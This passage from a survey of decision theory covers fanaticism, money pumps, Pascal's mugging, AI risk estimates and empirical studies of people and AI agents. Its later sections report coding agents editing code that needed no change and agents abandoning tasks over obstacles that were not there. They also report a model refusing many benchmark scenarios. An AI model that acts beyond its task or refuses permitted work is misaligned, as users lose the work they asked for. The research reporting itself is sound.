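An agent that never looks ahead would not pay the £10. But a trader could sell it the ticket for £10 plus its existing 1 in 16,000 chance of £10 million, and then offer the coin toss if the ticket won. The agent would end up with the chance it started with and £10 less.

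Resolute choice works better here at first. The agent can plan to keep the £1 million if it wins, which seems sensible. Kosonen objects using a version with possible losses. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the agent will have to choose between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 49% chance of ruin and a 51% chance of winning a penny. If the choice doesn't arise, the agent gets a penny. Viewed from the start, the gamble adds a 0.98 in 10,000 chance of ruin, just below the threshold, and a 1.02 in 10,000 chance of a penny, just above it. The agent therefore plans to take the gamble. If the choice does arise, a resolute agent will accept a 49% chance of ruin for a 51% chance of a penny.

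This objection seems decisive, because it does not depend on treating exploitation as a sign of irrationality. An agent that isn't resolute would still commit itself to the gamble in advance if it could. Kosonen adds that people who reject independence for other reasons may still rely on resolute choice, since it need not lead them to anything this bad.

Kosonen also considers a rule against any option that leads the agent to pay more than it needs to for a plan. This rule forbids paying the £10. But the trader can evade it by also raising the ticket's chance of winning from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 7,999. The agent is then buying a slightly better ticket than its old one, although the improvement is worth less than two pence.

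A related money pump exploits the threshold. An agent that ignores only outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000 would pay almost £1,000 to raise its chance of £10 million from 1 in 10,001 to 1 in 10,000, an improvement worth about ten pence in expected value. Kosonen considers this less serious because the agent gets something for its money.

Some discounters have cyclic preferences, so the dean's method works on them. The difference-making discounter with a 5% threshold has cyclic preferences among a certain $1,000,000 and two riskier options, so a trader could charge it $1,000 to keep the million it already has. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that discounters need a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore, and that any such procedure leads either to cyclic preferences or to verdicts as fanatical as those of orthodox decision theory.

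Barrett replies that fanatics face the same general difficulties as moderates. The two-coin case supports him, but a trader could run Kosonen's money pump with a lottery ticket, whereas nobody can offer a game with unlimited prizes.

### Drifting to a worse option

In Elga's two bets, an agent with imprecise credences may miss a sure gain. Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose an agent cannot rank saving 100 lives for certain against the gamble on saving 10²⁰. It swaps the certain rescue for the gamble, and later swaps the gamble for a certain rescue of 99 people, which it cannot rank against the gamble either. It ends up saving one person fewer than if it had made no swaps.

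The agent's preferences allow both swaps but require neither. It might refuse the first, or accept the gamble and keep it, so a trader cannot count on making a profit. An agent that knows about both offers can also protect itself by refusing the first, because accepting it cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to saving 100 and might lead to saving only 99.

Gustafsson uses this precaution to build a money pump that does force a loss. The agent starts with the option of saving 100 people, and the offers stop as soon as it accepts one.

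| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It saves 99 people | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It saves 98 people | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets the gamble | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets the gamble, but one extra person dies | It saves 100 people |

At offer 4 the agent cannot rank the worse gamble against saving 100 people, so it might accept the gamble. To avoid that risk, it would accept the ordinary gamble at offer 3. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between saving 98 people and taking the ordinary gamble. It cannot rank these either, so it might save only 98. To avoid that risk, it accepts offer 1 and saves 99, although it could have saved 100 by refusing every offer.

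Tarsney rejects the argument's assumption that offers the agent has already refused don't affect what it may do next. He treats preferences as a kind of intention about future choices, and holds that an agent must rule out any action if every plan that includes it is stochastically dominated by another available plan. The agent facing the four offers therefore rules out the worse gamble, because it could have the ordinary one, and rules out saving 98 or 99, because it could save 100. In the simpler case, an agent that swaps the certain rescue for the gamble forms a preference it previously lacked, and must intend not to accept the rescue of 99 later.

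Gustafsson objects that by offer 4 the ordinary gamble is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to care that it once was. This is his sunk-cost objection again, but it has less force here. A resolute fanatic has to keep a prize when it would rather have the game. Gustafsson accepts that an agent with incomplete preferences never has to choose something it likes less. Its earlier choices settle only what its preferences leave open. It can still lose by changing its intentions halfway, but an agent with complete preferences can also lose if it changes its mind. Tarsney conjectures that his rule blocks every pump against incomplete preferences, but he has no proof.

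Someone who satisfices on principle, as Slote recommends, can lose money without a series of offers. They may hand over £10 for nothing, as long as what they have left is good enough.

### The least exposed view

An agent with complete preferences and a bounded utility function that always rises with value avoids all these pumps. In the two-coin case, suppose the agent's utility for saving *n* lives is n/(n + 1,000,000). It then values the Small game at about 19 lives. It chooses the Large game, swaps a prize of 8 or 16, and keeps any larger one. Its preferences also satisfy independence, so it never has to give anything up to avoid its own later choices.

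A bounded utility function protects an agent from money pumps only on the assumption that the agent looks ahead and makes a finite number of choices. It did not help the owner of the ever-improving wine. A maximiser of expected value is just as safe unless gambles with infinitely many outcomes are possible. An agent with bounded utility is also still extremely cautious and reckless near the limits of its utility, even when it is safe from money pumps.

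### Constrained permissivism

Tarsney's own position is *constrained permissivism*. He is most convinced by the two-coin pump and the argument that General Anti-Fanaticism leads to cyclic preferences, and he concludes from them that full fanaticism and General Anti-Fanaticism are both irrational. On his view, rationality still permits any bounded utility function that rises with value, as well as incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism.

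An agent can come very close to fanaticism within these limits. Its utility might rise in proportion to value up to 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, or any larger number, before levelling off. Or it might intend to maximise expected value until it meets an option whose expected value is infinite, without deciding in advance what to do then. In the two-coin case this agent must choose the Large game and must not plan to swap every possible prize, though it need not decide beforehand which prizes it would keep. Once it keeps one, it must refuse any later offer worse than the Small game it turned down.

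The view leaves less room for rejecting long shots than for following expected value. For any finite list of options that expected value can rank, the view permits an agent to rank them in exactly the same way. But it permits no agent to have the circular rankings of someone who opposes all long shots.

Tarsney acknowledges several drawbacks of his view. He has to reject Anteriority, so two options can differ in rational appeal even if they give every possible person the same chances. His view also leaves some options unranked, which those who find completeness compelling will not accept. Finally, he has to give up the common belief that it is irrational to trade a certain, very good future for a one-in-a-googol chance of a better one.

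The most damaging objection is that the view permits too much. Pascal may hand over his wallet if his utility function levels off late enough and keep it if the function levels off early, so the view alone does not settle what he should do. Tarsney replies that the range of permissible choices is considerably narrower in real decisions, because people are very uncertain about the parts of the universe their choices do not affect.

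## Do real decisions resemble Pascal's mugging?

When people decide whether to vote, how much to spend on asteroid defences or which charities to support, their choice has only a small chance of affecting a very large outcome. If these chances are as small as the chance that the mugger is telling the truth, the dispute over fanaticism matters to ordinary life. If they are much larger, an agent may be able to choose well without settling that dispute.

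### How small the chances are

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin calculated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by the equivalent of $100, a vote for that candidate is worth $500 in expectation. The calculation doesn't assume an astronomical payoff.

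Asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 150 million years, a probability of about 1 in 1.5 million per century. The figure for this century is lower if astronomers have already ruled out most of the asteroids that could hit. In expectation, removing the risk would save about 5,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. At $3,500 a life, GiveWell's 2025 estimate for a vitamin A programme, that is worth about $19 million. Spending billions on this risk alone makes sense only if future generations count too.

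Estimates for extinction risk in general are much rougher. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median forecaster with a good record gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100, and the median specialist gave it 6%. Tarsney takes the lower figure and supposes that a tenth of the risk comes from biotechnology. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion would cut the biotechnology risk by at least 1% of its size. Together, these numbers imply that $250 billion would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Benjamin Todd, also in 2017, estimated more optimistically that $100 billion would lower the total risk by one percentage point.

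| Choice | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| Removing the danger from very large asteroids for a century | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Voting in the 2008 US presidential election | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Giving $3,500 to reduce extinction risk (Todd's estimate) | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Giving $3,500 to reduce extinction risk (lower estimate) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that projects aimed at the far future "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors", because it is hard to find a principle that rules them out without also ruling out voting, seatbelts or safer nuclear reactors. The table partly supports this. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude every choice in the table, and Monton's, at 1 in two quadrillion, would exclude only the mugger. But a threshold of 1 in a billion would keep the vote and exclude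 both donations, so small donations are easier to separate from ordinary behavior than Kokotajlo suggests.

That threshold, like Buffon's, excludes small risks that add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the risk of dying at roughly one in a billion on a one-mile drive and one in a million on a 500-mile drive, so a driver who decided mile by mile might never fasten a seatbelt.

Real cases also differ from the mugger's in that the prize is fixed. Nobody can raise the stakes of an election to make up for a voter's doubts.

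### Is concern about AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

On his blog Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow describes speaking at events with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who insisted that the possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow saw this as a version of Pascal's wager. The programmer Bram Cohen likewise compares predictions of AI catastrophe to the mugging in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. He argues that if people paid everyone who claimed to be an alien in need, con artists would end up with nearly all the world's resources. He recommends asking for evidence first and keeping the money in case a real alien turns up.

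Ozy Brennan replies in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that people who work on AI safety don't think the danger is improbable. When asked for the chance of human extinction within a decade, they gave Brennan figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and nobody said one in a sextillion. *On AI Doom* quotes similar figures of 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a "really, really bad outcome", 20% from Elon Musk for extinction and 50% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. These are personal judgements about different outcomes, and people who choose to work on a danger are likely to give it a high probability, but even 1% is a hundred trillion times Pascal's probability.

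Acting on the argument for AI safety can still be a Pascal's mugging even if the risk of catastrophe isn't minute, because the relevant probability is the chance that you avert the disaster. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to hell. A stranger offers to prevent this in exchange for your wallet, and points out that the chance of hell is 50%. That doesn't make the offer any better, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the result. Thornley thinks the chance of averting disaster is high enough in the case of AI to avoid this problem, because so much about the outcome is still unsettled.

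A rough calculation supports that view. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each lowers it by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, each saves 8,000 people in expectation, without counting future generations. Each worker's share would fall to the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ only if the whole group lowered the chance by just one in a trillion. Someone could doubt that the group will achieve a full percentage point, but they would need great confidence to put the figure as low as one in a trillion.

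People already act on chances of one in a million. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A single training session or pre-flight briefing removes only part of that risk, yet we admire pilots who prepare carefully.

Airlines, though, run millions of flights a year, so their combined precautions almost certainly save lives. All the work on AI safety together might save nobody, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the work didn't help. Someone who thinks a tiny individual contribution is worth making only when the group is likely to succeed can therefore approve of the pilot but have doubts about AI safety. But they must also think the group's chance of success is low, and governments and insurers routinely take a chance of one percentage point seriously.

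Sceptics may also mean that the percentages have no evidence behind them. Brennan's reply doesn't answer this objection, since a 20% estimate without evidence is no better than a 10⁻¹⁶ estimate without evidence. But the objection is about deep uncertainty and would apply just as well if the stakes were small. The objection also supports Doctorow against any argument that rests only on the possibility of disaster, however unlikely. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* avoids that mistake by naming a figure. It calls for precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive, so someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion can accept the principle and do nothing.

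### When uncertainty about everything else favours the long shot

So far the case for long shots has relied on expected value, which many of the agents in this dispute reject. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that these agents should often choose the long shot anyway, because it stochastically dominates the sure gain once they account for how little they know about the rest of the world.

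Suppose an agent cares about the total value of the world. The part of that value that its choice can't affect is the *background*, and the agent's uncertainty about it follows a *Laplace distribution* with scale *b*. This is a pointed curve whose height falls by a factor of about 2.718 with every *b* units from its peak. The agent can either add *s* to the total for certain or take a chance *p* of adding a larger amount *A*.

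To dominate, the long shot must be at least as likely as the sure gain to bring the total up to every level. Take a level at or below the peak, and consider the cases where the background alone falls short of it. The sure gain makes up the difference only if the shortfall is *s* or less, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−s/b). The long shot makes it up with probability *p*, provided that the shortfall is *A* or less. The long shot therefore does at least as well if

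p × (1 − e^(−A/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b)

For levels above the peak, near misses make up a smaller share of the shortfalls, so the condition is easier to meet. The long shot therefore dominates whenever

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−A/b))

If *A* is much larger than *b*, the denominator is almost 1. If *s* is much smaller than *b*, the numerator is almost s/b. With *s* = 1 and *b* = 1,000, the threshold is 0.0009995, or about 1 in 1,000. The table uses the same values with different prizes.

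| Prize (A) | Chance needed for equal expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1005 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0010 |

For prizes well below *b*, stochastic dominance requires almost exactly what expected value does, but far above *b* the threshold stops falling as the prize grows. An agent that follows only stochastic dominance must therefore take most ordinary long shots that have the higher expected value, though a mugger cannot persuade it just by promising more.

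Tarsney considers a spread (*b*) of a billion lives conservative for an agent that counts everyone's welfare, because nobody knows how large the universe is, how many beings live in it or whether their lives are good on average. At that spread, the threshold for a sure gain of 100 lives is one in ten million. The AI safety worker's one-in-a-million chance is above that, so if the work can only help, even an agent with bounded utility or a tail discounter should prefer it to saving 100 people for certain.

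Voting passes too. An hour at the polls takes about 1/700,000 of an 80-year life. If the right result is worth 10,000 lives, a prize far smaller than *b*, voting is worth the hour when the chance of changing the result is at least about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The voter's actual chance is more than 100 times that.

The $3,500 donor is a closer case. The money could instead save one life for certain, so the donation to reduce extinction risk dominates only if *b* is at least 3 billion lives on Todd's estimate, or 7 trillion on the lower one. If the donation's value depends on a vast future, and survival has only a 1% chance of leading to one, both figures rise a hundredfold. Tarsney thinks the donation probably does dominate, because uncertainty about how many animals have lived, and how well, makes the background uncertainty far greater than a billion lives.

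Bostrom's Pascal can refuse the mugger. He cares about his own happy days, and if his uncertainty about the rest of his life has a scale of 10,000 days, he needs a chance of 1 in 10,000 before giving up one of them. An impartial Pascal has a lower threshold. With *b* at a billion lives of 30,000 days each, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, still well above the 10⁻¹⁶ probability he gives the mugger's promise. But if *b* were more than about 330 billion lives, a large enough offer would dominate and he would have to pay, unless he had a lower credence in magicians. At 10⁻³⁰, he could refuse at either value of *b*, whatever the prize.

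The same limit applies to some demands that aren't muggings. At any moment, there is a tiny chance that you are carrying an undetected disease that could end humanity. Tarsney notes that maximising expected value might therefore require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Dominance probably doesn't require this, because the chance is so small compared with the burden of wearing the equipment.

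### What the argument depends on

Tarsney uses a thought experiment to explain how distant galaxies could affect what an agent ought to do, odd as that seems. Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching that total or any other. It is hard to see what reason he would still have to choose the safe option.

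The answer is less satisfying if Methuselah can open the box before he chooses. Whatever number he found, taking the sure 100 years would be reasonable again. Wilkinson's Indology objection has the same pattern, and anyone who found that pattern absurd there should be uneasy about it here.

The argument also needs a background with thick enough tails. If the background followed a bell curve, the probability of very low totals would fall so fast that almost all outcomes below a very low level would be only just below it. The sure gain would lift most of these above that level, so no long shot that might fail could dominate it. But even a small doubt about the bell curve restores the result. Suppose an agent is 99.9999% sure of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 and gives the remaining one-in-a-million probability to the Laplace curve. For *s* = 1 and a very large prize, the threshold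 is then about 0.005, only five times its value under the Laplace curve alone.

It is harder to guarantee that the long shot's success is independent of the background. If the long shot can succeed only when the background is already above the peak of its distribution, it can't make totals below the peak less likely, as the sure gain does. Work on extinction risk might have this defect, because the facts that determine whether a civilisation can survive its own technology may also determine how many others have survived elsewhere.

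The argument also requires value to be at least partly additive. An agent that cares about average well-being, or only about the difference it makes, can't simply add its own effect to a background total, so the argument doesn't apply to Barrett's difference-making discounter. In an infinite universe there may be no total to add to, a problem Tarsney leaves open.

In practice, the hardest condition to meet is that the long shot must not risk a vast loss. Suppose it has a chance *p* of adding *A* and a chance *q* of subtracting the same amount. With a Laplace background, it can dominate only if *p* is more than e^(A/b) times *q*. When the stakes are small compared with *b*, as in an election, the required ratio is barely more than 1, so a voter who is slightly more likely to help than to harm can still meet the condition. When *A* is 100 times *b*, the gain has to be more than 10⁴³ times as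 likely as the loss, though a curve with much thicker tails lowers that ratio to several hundred. For the AI safety worker, with 8 billion lives at stake and *b* at a billion, the Laplace ratio is about 3,000. Few people could claim to be that confident that their work won't backfire, but a *b* of a trillion lives would bring the ratio back close to 1.

Tarsney assumes throughout that the agent has precise probabilities. An agent with imprecise credences must repeat the comparison for every probability function in its set, and dominance requires it to choose the long shot only if the long shot dominates on all of them. Suppose *s* is one life, *p* could be anything from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, and *b* could be anything from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ lives. The threshold then ranges from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹. The long shot dominates on some combinations of *p* and *b* but not on others, so dominance permits either option.

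More uncertainty about the background can remove this disagreement by raising the lowest value of *b*. But it cannot help an agent that is clueless about whether its work makes extinction more or less likely, because on a probability function where the work only raises the risk, the sure gain dominates however large *b* is. Someone who rejects precise probabilities can therefore accept Tarsney's argument for voting, where the likely direction of the effect is clear enough, and deny that it requires anyone to work on extinction risk.

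## Which failure do people and AI agents show in practice?

The agents in these arguments follow their decision rules exactly, but people and AI systems seldom do. Researchers have studied which failure real agents are prone to by watching them choose between jams, gamble for small sums and repair software. The stakes were far smaller than 10²⁰ lives, so the results bear more directly on everyday paralysis than on fanaticism.

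### Too many jams

The best-known evidence that having more options can stop people from choosing comes from a grocery shop in California. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with 24 jams at some hours and 6 at others. The large display attracted 60% of the people who passed it, and the small one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar (4 of 145), compared with 30% at the small one (31 of 104). In a second experiment, students could write an optional essay for extra credit, and 74% of those offered 6 topics wrote one, compared with 60% of those offered 30.

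Researchers often failed to find this effect in later experiments. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero (0.02 standard deviations). The results varied widely, though, and in some experiments people did better with more options. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) therefore used 99 results to study when overload appears. They found it more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people are unsure what they want, and when they intend to choose rather than just browse.

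A shopper with a favourite jam can ignore the other 23. An agent under deep uncertainty often can't compare its options or say how much it values the outcomes, so overload seems more likely for it than for most shoppers. But leaving a shop without jam does almost no harm, so we can learn little from these experiments about how people choose when delay is harmful.

Barry Schwartz, the psychologist who later defended robust satisficing with Ben-Haim, treated Simon's distinction as a difference in personality. In 2002 he and his colleagues published a 13-question scale that separates *maximisers*, who look for the best option, from satisficers. One question asks whether people check other radio stations even when they are fairly happy with the current one. Among more than 1,700 people, those who scored higher as maximisers reported less happiness and more regret. A 2006 study by Iyengar, Rachael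 Wells and Schwartz followed graduating students as they looked for work. The maximisers avoided paralysis and found jobs that paid about 20% more, but they were less satisfied with them.

Other psychologists doubt that the scale measures one thing, because it mixes high standards with a habit of searching widely and difficulty making decisions. Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse (2008) wrote a scale that measures only the aim of getting the best, and found little connection with unhappiness. So regret may go with indecision rather than high standards. Unhappiness may also lead people to search more. The original scale therefore gives only weak support to the advice to settle for what is good enough.

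### Small chances, described and experienced

How people treat a small probability depends on how they learn about it. In *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose, a probability *p* counts in a decision as a weight *w*(*p*). Their 1992 version uses the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5% and a 0.1% chance a weight of about 1.4%. This overweighting helps explain why people buy lottery tickets.

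Taken literally, the formula implies that people are fanatical. It multiplies Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ by more than a million, and the theory values a gain of *x* at x^0.88, which has no upper limit. But the experiments behind the formula did not test probabilities anywhere near that small. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them, so the theory does not predict whether someone would pay the mugger.

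People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32. Of those told the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with only 20% of those who had to discover the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results. The second group typically saw about 15 results in total before choosing, so many rarely or never saw the 32.

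The same person may therefore overpay for a lottery ticket after reading the odds, and skip a seatbelt after years of safe journeys. Nobody has experience of an unprecedented catastrophe, so people may ignore the risk until someone describes it to them, and then give it too much weight.

### Overthinking in software agents

The term "analysis paralysis" has a more specific meaning in research on AI agents. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, watched 19 language models try to fix real software bugs from a test called SWE-bench Verified. By *overthinking* they meant relying on internal reasoning instead of acting and seeing what happens. One of the 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also served as the judge. It read about 4,000 records of these attempts (the paper gives both 4,018 and 3,908) and scored each from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the repair had worked. It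 looked for three patterns:

- *Analysis paralysis*: the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
- *Rogue actions*: after an error, the agent issues several actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- *Premature disengagement*: the agent stops because of what it predicts, without testing the prediction.

Rogue actions are closer to haste than to paralysis, so a high score doesn't reveal which way an agent went wrong.

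Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Among reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the share of bugs fixed, compared with about 16 among other models. Overthinking may not have caused the failures, because a model that doesn't understand the code may both plan too much and fail. The check on the scoring was also limited. Four experts scored 20 of the attempts, and the published comparison plots average scores for four models. The rank correlation was 0.8, but random rankings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six.

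The overthinking scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. OpenAI's o1 model, set to low reasoning effort, fixed 21.0% of the bugs for $400. When the researchers ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3% for $800. With three attempts it fixed 30.3% for $1,200, while a single attempt at high effort fixed 29.1% for $1,400. The model's overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort, so long reasoning was not itself the problem. A built-in format for using tools helped far more than choosing between attempts, raising the share of bugs fixed at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7%.

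### What newer agents do

Those models are now obsolete. The clearest failure in studies from 2026 is that agents act when they should leave things alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have changed nothing, but they made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Sometimes an agent noticed that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway.

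Telling agents to reproduce the bug first did not help. Telling them that they could also decide to do nothing helped a great deal, but it made them worse at a second task, in which an earlier repair had failed and the code still needed work:

| Instruction | Model | Left repaired code alone (correct) | Left faulty code alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 70.7% |
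| Bug report only | GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The instruction mostly made the agents more passive, whether or not the code needed work. More reasoning effort made no significant difference. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the bias towards action comes from training on tasks that always require a change. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

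Other agents commit too early. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that simulated customer-service agents running on the older GPT-4.1 models committed prematurely in 58 of 300 airline cases but only 2 of 240 retail cases, perhaps because few of the retail tasks called for a refusal. In trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often settled on an approach after too little exploration, so the researchers made them explore for a minimum time first, which is the opposite of the usual cure for paralysis.

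Agents can also fail to stop searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that the researchers had secretly broken. The agents whose judgements they recorded recognised the results as useless at least 97% of the time, but most of them kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It chose to answer only one of them at that point, but when the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

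This looks like the person who won't choose until they have seen every option, except that these agents already knew the search was getting nowhere. Telling the smaller models how many steps they had left made them answer at the last possible step. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubled their searches without improving their results. Agents only partly followed a written rule to stop after five useless results. Having the surrounding software enforce the rule worked, raising Haiku's success rate from 50% to 60% across six conditions, including some in which the tool recovered. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model that already stopped partly on the evidence, gained only about two percentage points. A satisficer's stopping rule can therefore help an agent that wouldn't apply it on its own.

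Users of current models can often choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents spend more at higher settings even on easy tasks, where an agent that weighed the value of each further computation would spend little at any setting. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at very high effort. For one combination of model and test, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, though repeated runs suggest that these losses were mostly chance.

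Turning reasoning off could also be wasteful. On easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna took about four times as many steps with reasoning off as it did at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. The best remedy was to start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest effort, but it requires a reliable check, which an agent deciding about the far future doesn't have.

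Whether an agent thinks too much or too little also depends on the task. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both faults repeatedly, but a different one was more common on each of its two tests. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort makes agents take more steps when they repair software, but in customer service they take about the same number and think longer between them. Premature disengagement also still occurs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concluded it could not reach an online document and gave up without searching for it.

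These studies show that an agent can go wrong by acting too readily, and that a remedy for either this fault or analysis paralysis can produce the other. They don't show that analysis paralysis has become rarer, because none of them repeats Cuadron's scoring on current models.

### Gambles offered to language models

Researchers have measured models' attitudes to risk mostly by asking them to choose between hypothetical gambles. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models showed some of the patterns prospect theory describes in people. More recent models often calculate expected payoffs instead. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models closely matched those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation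 for people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons between related models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main reason some models choose by expected payoff.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend across model generations. It measured how many guaranteed tokens each model considered as good as a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10. The figure was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is as close to risk-neutral as the test could measure using whole-token steps. The older models usually calculated the expected value too, but they more often departed from it because of the details of the situation.

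Claude Opus 5 was an exception, making strongly risk-averse choices in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, an AI could either make 14% of its decisions without human review or accept a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. Opus 5 chose the 14%, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. This choice hardly shows risk aversion, because an agent that doesn't want more of something has no reason to gamble for it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the models' attitudes to risk from how much they value each good.

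The main analysis had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused to answer so often. In the same scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Its refusals therefore look more like a reaction to phrasing than like caution.

Being risk-neutral about a 50% chance of 20 tokens also doesn't imply fanaticism. An agent whose utility levels off only after a trillion tokens would give the same answers as one whose utility never levels off. When the researchers raised the expected value of a money gamble from $10 to $10 million, the four leading models they tested all became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's expected value.

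The St. Petersburg game is a more direct test. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how many dollars they would pay to play. Two or three models, depending on the randomness setting, put no limit on their bid. The others named finite sums, with a median of $10 at one setting and $20 at the other. People also bid low, so the models' answers look human and sensible.

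But the researchers then offered a version that ends after 20 tosses and has an expected value of $21, and nearly all the models bid $21. At the setting where the median bid for the full game was $10, at least eleven models must have bid more for the shortened game than for the full one. No reasonable attitude to risk explains this, because the full game stochastically dominates the shortened one. The models may have given a familiar answer to a famous puzzle and calculated only when the puzzle changed. The researchers also told the models that they had $100 or $10,000, and classified 13 of the 28 as bidding almost all of it.

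None of these studies tested Pascal's mugging. The closest test is the one with astronomical prizes, in which Qwen3-8B hardly ever chose the safe option before it was trained to be risk-averse. The model is small and the prizes were imaginary, but this is the best evidence so far that a language model without such training can behave like a fanatic.

### From stated choices to conduct

A model's stated choices may not predict what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a way to measure the gap between the principle a model claims to follow and the one its choices fit. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared to care more about others when asked directly than when making choices in games. A model that refuses a gamble may dislike risk or doubt the odds, and *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*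 (2026) describes a way to separate the two. A stricter method is to give the model's choices real consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this by having 20 models perform the tasks they picked. Nobody seems to have tested long shots this way, though there are proposals to let models spend small winnings.

An agent's conduct can also differ from its answers because a task has limits that a single gamble lacks. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that must stop when its budget reaches zero. In their example, an AI assistant earns or loses points according to how satisfied a user is, and the user leaves if the total falls to zero. The assistant has 10 points and one reply left:

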